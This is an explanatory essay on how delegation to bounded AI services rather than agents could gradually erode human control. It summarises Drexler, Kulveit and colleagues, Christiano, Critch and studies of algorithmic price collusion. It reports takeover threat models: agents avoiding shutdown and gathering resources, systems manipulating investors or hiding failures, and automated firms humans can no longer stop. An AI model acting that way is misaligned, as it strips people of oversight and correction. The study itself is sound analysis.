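# Gradual loss of human control through delegation to AI services that are not agents

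## What AI services are, and what it means to lose control gradually

Gradual loss of control, in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), means a slow decline in people's ability to steer their economy, government and culture as machines take over their work and decisions. In the better-known scenario, a powerful AI system with its own aims escapes its makers and suddenly seizes control. The gradual version doesn't require such a system. It can happen through delegation, in which a person or institution gives an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle. For example, a bank lets a scoring program decide loan applications, a news site lets a ranking program arrange its front page, or a ministry lets a text generator draft its replies to citizens. Each act of delegation may be sensible on its own, but thousands of them could add up to a loss of control that nobody planned.

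### Services and agents

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, with bounded resources and time, and pursues no open-ended goal. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) builds its account of advanced AI around this idea. His standard example is a translator, which takes text in one language, returns it in another, and then stops. No run needs to depend on an earlier one. A translator works better the more it encodes about history, chemistry and human motives, and it could in principle surpass every human translator while still doing nothing between requests.

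An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. As a working test, Drexler (2018) counts a system as an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, and if it plans and interacts with the world. The test comes from the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, which shares its title with the later report. By this test, a self-driving car is an agent and the translator is not.

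The difference matters because the classic arguments about AI takeover assume open-ended goals. A system whose goal has no limit in scope or time has reason to avoid shutdown and to gather money, computing power and influence, since these help with almost any goal. A translation service has no such reason, because pursuing them would only divert resources from the sentence it is translating. But Drexler adds that the human organisations using such services would naturally continue to pursue power and resources, even if the software does not.

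### The services model

Drexler's report proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to the picture of advanced AI as one general-purpose mind that rewrites its own code until it surpasses its makers. The model starts from the fact that AI systems are products of research and development, which consists of tasks such as designing networks, finding better training methods and testing the results. If AI can take over human tasks piece by piece, it can take over these too, and some AI services will then develop new services. When a client brings a job that no existing service can do, the development services build one that can. The services are therefore as general collectively as the single mind would be, although no individual system is.

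In this model, developing a service is separate from using it. A translation system need not contain the machinery that trained it; the next version is developed and tested elsewhere, then replaces the old one. Large services call on smaller ones. Some products are agents with stable and limited goals, useful for jobs such as driving. Drexler also argues that pressure for efficiency keeps the products narrow. Just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, he expects that a translator tuned for cost as well as quality will not have spare capacity for planning routes.

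The point about narrowness has held up less well than the rest. A single large language model now translates, summarises, writes code and holds conversations, so one system often has the breadth that the report predicted would come from a collection of systems. Tasks can still be bounded, since a request to translate a page is as self-contained as before. But the limits now depend mostly on how somebody sets the model up, and much less on what the model can do.

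Drexler meant the services model both as a description of how AI was developing and as advice about how to develop it. He thought people would probably build general agents anyway unless someone actively prevented it. AI agents are in wide use in late 2026, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws on 177,000 software tools that let agents act. The services model therefore describes only part of today's AI, but governments and firms might choose an economy of services alone as a policy. Such an economy is worth studying by itself because, if people could lose control through services alone, keeping agents out would not be enough to prevent it.

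### Four hard cases

Translation is an easy case. For harder ones, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) supplies a useful yardstick in the form of four characteristics that make a system more agent-like, especially in combination:

- underspecification: operators state a goal without spelling out how to reach it;
- directness of impact: the system's actions affect the world with no human in between;
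- goal-directedness: the system behaves as if its makers built it for one measurable objective;
- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions over a long horizon.

A credit-scoring program is a service that predicts an applicant's chance of repayment from their record. It is much like the predictive models that Drexler treats as fixed functions, and it carries nothing over from one applicant to the next. Its predictions sometimes cover the life of a thirty-year mortgage, but it doesn't plan. The bank determines how directly the score affects applicants. One bank might have a loan officer read the score and then decide, while another might have software reject everyone below a cut-off without human review. Both banks may use the same scoring program, so a plain service can have effects as direct as any agent's.

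Trading algorithms can be services or agents. A pension fund might use a program to sell a million shares in small lots between noon and four o'clock, so as not to depress the price. The program trades without asking anyone, but it is a service because the size of the order and the deadline limit what it does. A program with a standing mandate to grow a pot of money and the freedom to pick its own positions day after day is an agent. Published definitions disagree about whether even the first program is an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) recalls the textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, under which anything that perceives its environment and acts on it is an agent. That includes both programs, and even a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use a narrower definition in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. In the wording that *Human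 Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts from them, agents carry out goal-directed actions across multiple domains with limited external control. A program that only sells shares arguably doesn't act across multiple domains.

A recommendation feed is also a service. Each time someone opens the app, the system scores the candidate videos or posts, returns a ranked list and stops. The company sets the objective, often clicks or viewing time. But if engineers train the system to increase a person's viewing over several months, rather than just win the next click, today's ranking starts to depend on future rankings. The system then becomes somewhat more like an agent, although the feed looks the same to the viewer. A feed can also be harmful while remaining a service. Drexler lists addictive games and comfortable filter bubbles among the things AI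 services already produce, and he expects them to produce many more things that please the people they harm.

The coding assistant is an agent because it works over many steps and chooses them itself. A programmer asks for a new feature, and the assistant reads the files, forms a plan, writes code, runs the tests and revises for hours with nobody watching. Drexler would also count it as a service, because its assignment ends. In the 2018 talk he remarked that many services are "agent-services". His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further and says that "agentic" workflows organise task-focused behaviour, as opposed to the autonomous pursuit of goals. That may well be true of many such products. But if every agent whose assignment ends counts only as a service, the distinction between services and agents no longer separates a translator from a system that spends hours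 deciding what to do next, which is the difference at issue.

No sharp line divides these cases, partly because each of the four characteristics comes in degrees and partly because the same model can fall on either side. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise grade agents along four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality), and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of an expert meeting called the Columbia Convening, avoids a yes-or-no definition. *How are AI agents used?* attributes an agent's autonomy to how people configure the system rather than to the tools it can use, and a language model that works alone for hours can also complete a single line of code and stop.

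The mathematics of rational choice doesn't help to tell agents from other systems either. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anything whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some numerical score, its utility function. Drexler points out that these conditions are far too easy to meet for the theorem to identify agents. A system that never does anything meets them, and so does any system that acts only once, since a single choice has no other choice to conflict with. The translator meets them trivially too. Arguments about services therefore have to rely on the clear cases, such as translation, scoring and ranking. Whether many services together might start to behave like an agent is a separate question.

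### Losing control by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gave the slow scenario its current name. The term means a step-by-step loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes, without a sudden takeover. The paper's case for expecting this loss rests on a two-part account of why economies, states and cultures serve people at all.

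People exercise explicit control when they deliberately steer institutions, for example by voting, striking, regulating or boycotting. Shoppers do this when they boycott a clothing chain until it drops an abusive supplier.

Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because the institutions depend on people's work, taxes, spending and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with a cup of coffee. In a rich country anyone with a little money can buy one, thanks to farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas, most of whom act out of self-interest and have never thought about that customer. The system provides coffee without anyone having to vote for it, because customers have money to spend, and they have money mainly because other people will pay for their work.

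A purchase can contribute to implicit alignment or be an act of explicit control, depending on the buyer's purpose. Someone who buys a coffee because it tastes good contributes slightly to implicit alignment, while someone who pays extra for beans from a cooperative, hoping to change how growers live, is using explicit control. Delegation can weaken implicit alignment without removing explicit control. When a café replaces its baristas with machines, the baristas can still vote, but the owners have one less reason to keep them paid and content.

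People have control over institutions only in the aggregate, and that control has never been complete. No single coffee drinker controls the coffee trade, and hardly any voter decides an election. Kulveit and colleagues call present institutions "fairly aligned" with what people want, but don't claim that the institutions are just or that they satisfy everyone. A loss of control here means a decline from that modest level.

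The decline has a milder and a harsher form. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less influence over society. A family might live comfortably on a state payment or dividends, with better medicine and more entertainment than its grandparents had, but its wishes would have almost no effect on what gets built, taught or sold in its town. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. The same family might be unable to afford rent and electricity because AI operations outbid households for land and power, even though virtual worlds cost almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues think both could happen during strong economic growth.

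It is debatable whether the milder, relative form is a catastrophe, or even bad. The paper concedes that a relative loss of control over culture is not obviously bad in itself, and its concern is that people would be less able to correct a harmful drift. It is firmer on the economy, where it calls a relative loss an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. Someone who cares more about comfort and safety than about having a say could reasonably accept the relative form, provided it did not slide into the absolute one.

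### Humanity's loss and most people's loss

"Loss of human control" can mean that no person or group can still change the outcome, or that only the few who own or command the services can. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Kulveit and colleagues observe that existing debate often concerns AI concentrating power in a small group, and ask readers to also consider that AI systems might gain a great deal of power at the expense of people in general.

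It is easy to picture power passing to AI agents, but a credit score cannot hold power in any ordinary sense. If humanity loses control through services alone, that must mean that nobody holds the power, because the outcome arises from many systems and incentives and no one can change it. Suppose that all the large banks use software to score applicants, and that the scores shut certain neighbourhoods out of credit. If a bank's directors could change the rule but choose not to, the applicants have lost influence to the directors. If any bank that changed the rule would lose so much business to its rivals that it soon had to change back, the directors can't change the outcome either, and only the state could still step in.

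Drexler is mostly concerned that a few people will hold control while the rest lose it. In the 2018 talk he worried less about whether technology companies could build AI that does what they intend than about whether the companies shared everyone else's aims, and he thought that human decision makers with AI at their disposal deserved more attention than AI systems acting alone. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned that everyone will lose control, which they argue can happen even if individuals and institutions merely follow their local incentives. The first outcome can lead to the second if competition among the few gradually takes away their choices. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. A fall in workers' bargaining power, for instance, is a sign that most people are losing influence, but it doesn't show whether the owners could still reverse the trend.

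## The argument that people could lose influence with no AI agent involved

Kulveit and colleagues argue for gradual disempowerment from six claims and conclude that it need not come from any agentic action by AI. If they are right, the argument should still work when every AI system in it is a bounded service, like the translator or the credit scorer. But some of the claims may need AI that can do nearly everything people do. That requirement is separate from agency, because a large collection of services can do most jobs without containing an agent. The list gives each claim and what it depends on.

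1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, are roughly aligned with human interests. This describes the present and depends on no AI at all.
2. Several things maintain that rough alignment, including votes, consumer demand and the systems' reliance on human work and thought. This also describes the present.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve people less well. Task-by-task replacement is enough to cause some decline, but a steep decline needs AI that can do nearly everything people do.
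4. AI may outcompete people for important roles partly because it follows its instructions more ruthlessly, which could pull the systems further from human interests. A narrow service can do this within a single task.
5. When one system becomes misaligned, others are more likely to follow, as when rich companies sway a government. The effect travels through money, law and persuasion, so it needs neither agents nor very broad AI.
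6. People could therefore lose their influence step by step, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case humanity could die out. This needs AI that can do nearly everything, or some other reason why people could not recover what they had lost.

None of the six strictly needs an agent. That includes the fourth, where the word "ruthlessly" might suggest one but can just mean that software applies its objective without exception. A loan officer may bend a rule for a customer who has just lost a job, and an editor may refuse to promote a cruel video that would get a lot of clicks. A scoring or ranking service applies its objective every time. If people's scruples used to soften the effects of a bad incentive, replacing those people with a service removes that protection, even though the service isn't an agent.

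In its summary of Kulveit and colleagues, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours defends the claim that present systems are roughly aligned by pointing out that humanity has become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026), an essay on the argument's starting point, questions the basis for judging this good enough. It cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. This doesn't refute the argument, which requires only that people have some influence to lose. But if the means of correction are already weak, people have less room for error than the six claims suggest.

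The last claim is the hardest to establish. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone meets neither condition. A hospital may depend on a scheduling service around the clock, but its staff still control the rota if they could go back to doing it themselves within a month.

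### What follows if the services are narrow

The economic part of the argument assumes that AI competes with people across nearly all cognitive work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and the people they displaced could usually move to others. If AI can do those other tasks too, displaced workers have no work to move to, and employers and governments lose a major reason to care whether people are content.

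A narrower services economy would not go that far. An insurance company might use services to read claims, estimate repair costs and draft letters, but it would still need people to inspect odd cases, negotiate with garages and calm angry customers. Those people could resign or strike, and the company would have to take that into account in how it treated them. The implicit alignment that comes from needing people would be weaker than before, but some of it would remain.

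How much influence people keep depends on which tasks stay with them. When a port automates its cranes, the crane drivers lose the power to halt the port by refusing to work, but the pilots who guide ships into the harbour keep it. People have less influence overall, and a smaller group holds what remains. If people only sign off what a service proposes, they may have hardly any leverage, even with full formal authority. The argument from narrow services therefore supports the conclusion that many people would lose some influence, but not that nearly everyone would lose nearly all of it.

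But an economy of narrow services may not stay narrow, since in Drexler's model the collection keeps growing to meet new requests. Together, many single-task services could displace people as thoroughly as one system that does all the same tasks. People's bargaining position depends on the share of useful work that still requires them, however broad or narrow each service is.

In an economy without agents, people might still be needed to decide which tasks to set, in what order and for what purpose, since a service acts only on request. A ban on agents would reserve that work for people, but it might occupy very few of them, because one manager with good services can set tasks that used to occupy a department.

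### Why sensible handovers can add up to a loss

80,000 Hours, following Kulveit and colleagues, sketches how the process might start. A financial firm adopts trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These early adopters feel no loss of power, and their success leads competitors to copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule the strategy its AI recommends, and the share price falls because the AI's strategy was better.

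Choices that benefit each firm can leave all of them worse off, as this example with invented numbers shows. Each of 100 firms decides whether to hand a certain kind of decision to an AI service. Doing so gains the firm 3 units but also causes a loss of influence worth 5 units, split equally among all 100 firms, where each firm includes its owners and workers. Each firm therefore bears only 0.05 units of the loss it causes, so it is 2.95 units better off if it adopts the service, whatever the others do.

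| Other firms that adopt | Result for a firm that refuses | Result for a firm that adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2.95 |
| 50 | −2.50 | +0.45 |
| 99 | −4.95 | −2.00 |

So all 100 firms adopt. Each gains 3 units from its own handover and loses 5 from the hundred handovers together, which leaves it 2 units worse off than if no firm had adopted. Until 60 firms have adopted, only the firms that refused are worse off than at the start. From the 61st handover on, the adopters are worse off too, but a firm that reverses its choice alone makes its own position even worse.

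More generally, with N firms, a gain of g and a total cost of c, each firm adopts if g is greater than c/N, and the group loses if c is greater than g. The trap exists whenever both are true. A single owner of all the firms would refuse, because the full cost of 5 exceeds the gain of 3. Two independent owners are enough to create the trap, because each would bear only 2.5 of the cost of its own handover.

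The illustration doesn't require an agent or near-complete automation, because a handover to a credit scorer affects the sums in the same way as any other handover. It does assume that a handover destroys more influence than it creates value, which nobody has measured. It also counts influence in the same units as profit, which is artificial. The even split probably overstates the firms' share of the lost influence, because much of the loss would fall on outsiders such as former clerks and ordinary voters. If all of it fell on outsiders, even a single owner would make the handover.

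*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a more detailed economic model of a closely related case, in which the loss that firms share is the spending of the workers they lay off. Each firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm s, the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI, and removes ℓ of consumer spending from the whole sector. With N firms, each bears only ℓ/N of the loss it causes. The difficulty of automating each further task rises at a rate k, so a firm stops at the fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms chose together to maximize their total profit, they would stop at the smaller fraction (s − ℓ)/k.

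The gap between these two levels is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. It is zero for a monopolist and widens as competitors enter. In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and they recover 30 per cent of lost pay from other sources. With very many competitors, firms in this example automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms automate more than is good for them collectively, because automating is each firm's best choice even if it knows exactly what its rivals will do. Voluntary agreements fail for the same reason. A universal basic income raises living standards but doesn't change the incentive to automate. The remedy that works in their model is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it imposes on other firms. The model concerns lost sales rather than lost influence.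 In its basic form it also assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector, though the problem persists when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax that assumption. The model does show that fully informed firms, automating one task at a time, can leave both their owners and their workers worse off.

Such taxes are best known as a remedy for pollution. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves the whole cost of treating it but suffers only a small part of the damage. Governments have sometimes solved this problem, even across borders, as when they agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes, and that scientists could measure the ozone. Governments have done much less well with greenhouse gases, which come from almost every human activity.

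Lost influence looks more like greenhouse gas emissions, since it has countless small sources, but there is no instrument to measure its effects. Another difference from pollution could matter more. If delegation to AI services weakens people's influence over companies and governments, it also weakens their means of correcting the problem, whereas ten years of smoke do not make a ministry less able to tax a factory. If the problem is real, that is a reason to act while the services are still narrow.

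### How losses spread, and the shifted burden

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example is the largest employer in its region, and it replaces most of its claims staff with AI services. The staff union shrinks, so it has less money for the candidates and the local newspaper it used to support. The insurer makes more profit and pays a larger share of the region's taxes, so the regional government listens to it more closely and grants its request for lenient rules on automated decisions. Residents get their news through a feed that ranks stories by clicks, and stories about insurance rules rarely get many. The next employer then finds it easier to automate. People's loss of influence begins in the economy and spreads to the state and the local culture, with no AI agent involved.

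Kulveit and colleagues also published the argument at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. That version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, illustrates the link between economy and state with a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, much as some states are funded by oil. Such a state has little incentive to ensure that its citizens have a say. AI could also give it unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for citizens to organise against it. Culture may also encourage people to hand over decisions if they come to regard doing so as the modern thing to do.

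Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy system to correct a failing one only shifts the burden. If automation takes away people's wages, for example, the state can tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone an income. But a household that used to rely on both its wages and its vote then relies on its vote alone, and it faces a government that no longer needs its work or its taxes. Wages always depended on the state too, since courts enforce employment contracts, but a worker whose savings the government seizes can start earning again next month, which someone with no work to sell can't do.

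The word "only" is too strong, though. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and often depend on state payments, yet governments hesitate to cut those payments because pensioners vote. Moving a burden to a sturdier institution can be an improvement. But pensioners have advantages that a permanently jobless population would lack, such as working children who expect pensions of their own and a widely accepted claim to have earned the money. Their case shows that people can keep political influence after they stop working, but not that a society could manage this if hardly anyone worked.

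Because the systems are linked, a correction in one can also spread to others. A boycott can lead to a new law, which can change what companies do. If a loss of influence in one system always worsened losses in the others, it would be hard to explain how child labour laws or the weekend came about.

### The objection that people would fight back

Jedlička's central objection, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), is that the gradual scenarios leave out corrections of this kind and contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines the six-claim argument and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He calls both technologically deterministic, meaning that technology drives events in them while people look on without interpreting what is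 happening or organising against it.

He names several social processes that could change the course of events. People act on what they believe about a technology as well as on what it does, just as a false rumour can bring down a sound bank. They also organise, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. He thinks the workers AI now displaces may be better placed to organise than earlier machine-breakers were, because many of them are highly skilled.

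Early decisions can also have lasting effects, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did on the width of its railway tracks. The United States, the European Union and China have different institutions, so Jedlička doubts that AI will spread uniformly enough to disempower people everywhere. The EU's social protections, for instance, might help it absorb job losses. In private life, he expects some people to grow attached to AI companions and defend them, and others to feel that AI limits their freedom and turn against it.

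He calls his alternative a social singularity. A singularity usually means a hypothetical point at which AI development transforms everything. Jedlička's version is a break in society that people cause because they expect that point to arrive, and it could happen long before then. People's reaction might speed up AI development, redirect it or stop it. Stopping it would make the prediction self-defeating.

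The criticism is fair, because the six claims contain no account of who would resist, when, or with what success. But the historical examples support it less well than they first appear to. Jedlička himself notes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact. The screenwriters were in a stronger position because the studios still needed people to write scripts. Their strike is therefore also evidence that people's influence depends partly on their work. It is much less clear what a strike could achieve once nobody needs the strikers. Resistance is most likely to succeed while services are narrow and organisations still need people for everything else.

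Some of the processes Jedlička describes would also make matters worse. He expects that workers and companies who depend on the AI industry might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it. Differences between countries offer protection only if the slower adopters stay slow, and a country whose companies keep losing customers to faster rivals may decide to speed up. He grants that some paths may still end in disempowerment, that societies are not guaranteed to correct themselves, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

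### The objections from good advice, ownership and votes

A different objection accepts that most people could lose influence but denies that everyone would. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If engineers can make AI do what its users intend, these leaders will have truthful, superhuman AI assistants that could warn them if they were on course to lose control. Because the group is small and its members deal with one another repeatedly, they should be able to reach an agreement and keep it. Davidson guesses that a loss of control by all humans even with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

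In the illustration of the 100 firms, a truthful adviser would tell every director that universal adoption will leave them all 2 units worse off, but that adopting is still the better choice for each firm. The warning alone changes nothing, just as perfect foresight changes nothing in the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. AI could instead help by finding terms that everyone accepts and catching those who cheat. This would help less if more parties had to agree. Two governments could reach a bargain, but one that must also bind thousands of competing suppliers, agencies and political parties is far harder to police, and a chief executive who holds back alone may lose the job to someone who will adopt.

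People also have to act on a warning. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have still cut emissions too slowly. A smaller difficulty is that an advisory service answers the question it is asked. A minister who asks how to clear a backlog of benefit claims will get a plan for doing that, and may never think to ask what the department will no longer be able to do once the plan is carried out.

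Davidson also tries to make the best case against his own view, and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, plus hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular markets. Customers prefer products that play down the loss of control. Truthful products remain on sale, but many people take their warnings as an attack, and those who heed them tend to use less AI and so lose ground. The scenario depends partly on agents, because some of its AI systems pursue their own preferences and take a growing share of the economy, but the part about products that tell customers what they want to hear requires only services.

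He also objects to treating every handover as a loss, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might make better decisions and leave them with more effective control over their situation. This is a fair point against any measure that only counts delegated decisions. For example, a town has arguably gained control of its traffic if it lets a service time its traffic lights and can change the settings whenever residents complain.

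Davidson's main economic objection is that if people no longer earn wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. He expects extreme inequality, with some people still firmly in charge. The objection is even stronger when the AI systems are services rather than agents, because a credit scorer can't own shares or open a bank account, so all the income goes to people or to organisations that people own.

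But people can own something without directing it. An investor in an index fund owns small shares of many companies and runs none of them. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how much it collects or how the government spends it. Earlier monarchs had a great deal of say over both. They lost that power through a civil war, the execution of Charles I in 1649 and the overthrow of James II in 1688, so the monarchy is a doubtful precedent for a loss that nobody notices. Like the bank directors with their scoring rule, the owners of AI services keep effective control only while competition leaves them free to act differently.

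Ownership protects only owners. Everyone else would have to rely mainly on votes, which have a major advantage over the separate decisions of firms because a legislature can bind all the firms in its territory at once, for example by taxing handovers. But a legislature might not do so, even if most voters wanted it to. Gilens and Page found that even fairly large majorities of Americans who wanted a policy change generally didn't get it.

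A national law also binds only the firms in that country. Suppose that 70 of the 100 firms are in a country that bans the handover, and the other 30 are abroad and adopt. Each foreign firm ends up 1.5 units ahead and each domestic firm 1.5 units behind, so the domestic firms will press for repeal. But if everyone adopted, each firm would be 2 units behind, so the domestic firms are still better off with the ban. With these invented numbers, the ban is worth keeping as long as fewer than 40 of the firms are abroad. If more than 40 are abroad, a country acting alone does better to let its own firms adopt.

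## How separate services can produce an outcome nobody chose

In the example of the 100 firms, every director could work out where the handovers would lead. In practice people often can't, because the result comes from services that different organisations run for different reasons. Two essays describe how this might happen. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, blames the pursuit of easily measured targets, while the AI researcher Andrew Critch blames competition. Both essays are thought experiments, but research on pricing software provides some evidence about parts of them.

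### Optimising what people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts by distinguishing goals that people can measure quickly from goals that they can't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but trial and error can't show whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano's other examples include reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper versus increasing their control over resources. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can search through a huge number of possible strategies.

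This kind of trial and error doesn't require an agent. Suppose an electricity company uses a service to write replies to its customers, and tests a thousand versions to see which leads to the fewest complaints. The winning version may solve more problems, but it may also put the complaints form at the end of a long message, where fewer customers find it. Nobody at the company asked for that, and the service has no aim beyond writing the next reply. It can happen because the company picks whichever version gets the fewest complaints.

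Suppose each version's score is H + S, where H is real help and S is the effect of discouraging complaints. If H and S are independent and normally distributed, real help accounts on average for a fraction var(H)/(var(H) + var(S)) of the winner's lead, where var is the variance. If the variances are equal, customers still benefit, but only half as much as the scores suggest. Customers end up worse off if discouraging complaints does enough harm, for instance by leaving dangerous faults unreported. They also gain less and less if the company runs out of ways to help them before it runs out of ways to discourage complaints.

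Christiano expects attempts to prevent manipulation to fail eventually. At first, people notice the problems, improve the measures and forbid the worst practices. As the system becomes more complex, these fixes become too hard for people to work out, so they delegate that task to machine learning too, which again optimizes something measurable. In one of his examples, police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating citizens. In another, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. That would weaken Davidson's argument that owners will stay in charge, because these investors would receive income but lack control. Many people would be getting richer in the meantime, so there might never be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

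Bounded services could produce the early part of this story, but the later part seems to require planning. To hide police failures from journalists and independent surveys year after year, a system would have to anticipate who will investigate and how. Christiano never limited his argument to services. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared large-scale delegation to hiring 100 billion employees, who eventually would not want people to roll back the changes. A service such as a credit scorer has no wants, so if an economy of services resisted correction, the resistance would have to come from the people and companies that profit from it.

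The halfway stage may also be short. In the comments on his essay, Christiano conceded that the period he describes could look brief to an onlooker, because he expected AI to transform the world soon afterwards. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also writes about AI risk, replied that the intermediate scenarios are unstable. He thinks people with fairly well-aligned AI will use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by feeds that maximise clicks. He expects people who can no longer undo such harms to go on to lose nearly all control. His hopeful scenario assumes that anyone able to reverse a harm also has reason to, and the 100 firms show how that assumption can fail.

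### Competition and the production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing the destination. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

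He applies the idea to a story he calls the production web. Technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, because they close deals faster, and eventually they need nothing from anyone outside their network. People get cheap goods in abundance, so a court would struggle to find that the companies had harmed consumers. By the time people understand that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. In the end the companies use up resources such as farmland and drinking water.

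Critch then retells the story with different participants and the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up with the companies. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with loose rules attract the business, and stricter countries either relax their rules or decline. Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop, which corrects departures from a course as a thermostat corrects the temperature. If a company keeps its human managers, it loses business to companies that replace theirs, so the overall course doesn't change.

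If this is right, making each AI system safe will not be enough. Critch also wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he admits that nobody has worked out what that level is, and to find ways for companies to cooperate more. He thinks some such processes could be good. He supports a proposal for a market in which companies compete to supply better ways of regulating AI, and hopes it would be just as hard to derail.

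Competition alone could explain why people drop out of most decisions in this story, but not why the result should be fatal. A company whose software does exactly what the shareholders want can be as automated and as fast as any other, and it can pay its profits to people, who will spend some of them on food and water. Competition forces the company to produce efficiently, but it doesn't force the owners to use the proceeds against themselves. Critch reaches extinction by adding that the companies' real objectives are encoded in large networks that nobody fully understands, and that governments could not shut the companies down without a civil war.

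The production web is also not a pure services economy, because its companies are agents in the usual sense. They negotiate, expand and defend their facilities with hardly any human involvement, though Critch avoids calling the process itself an agent.

### Pricing software

Petrol stations, hotels and online shops increasingly let software set their prices. Each program has one narrow job. If several of them together keep prices high without anyone agreeing to it, that is a small, measurable example of what both essays describe.

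Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in computer simulations. They used a standard economic model in which a few firms repeatedly set prices for competing products, and gave each firm a simple learning method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it might charge, given the prices in the previous round. Usually it picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries one at random. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it charged:

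new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight the program gives to future profit. The programs couldn't send each other messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They measured profits on a scale where 0 per cent is the profit under normal competition and 100 per cent is what the firms would earn by pricing as a single monopoly. Two firms reached about 85 per cent in one representative setting. Three firms reached 64 per cent and four reached 56. Prices also stayed high when firms had different costs or faced uncertain demand.

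The high prices lasted because the programs had learned to punish price cuts. When one program undercut the other, its rival lowered its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high level. Suppose, for illustration, that each firm earns 10 a round at the high price. A firm that undercuts earns 14 in that round but only 8 in each of the next three, so it gains 4 and then loses 6. A program that gives enough weight to future rounds will learn not to undercut.

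A program that considered only the current round would ignore the punishment. These programs' decisions depend on one another over time, which is one of the four characteristics that make a system more agent-like. The programs are still bounded, because they can only choose a price, but this type of collusion requires services with some foresight. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice to settle, in a simulated market far more stable than a real one. In an article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is still hard to assess.

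In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Comparing users with non-users could still mislead, because a station might adopt the software just when local conditions were changing. They therefore relied on adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which affect whether a station gets the software but should have little to do with local conditions.

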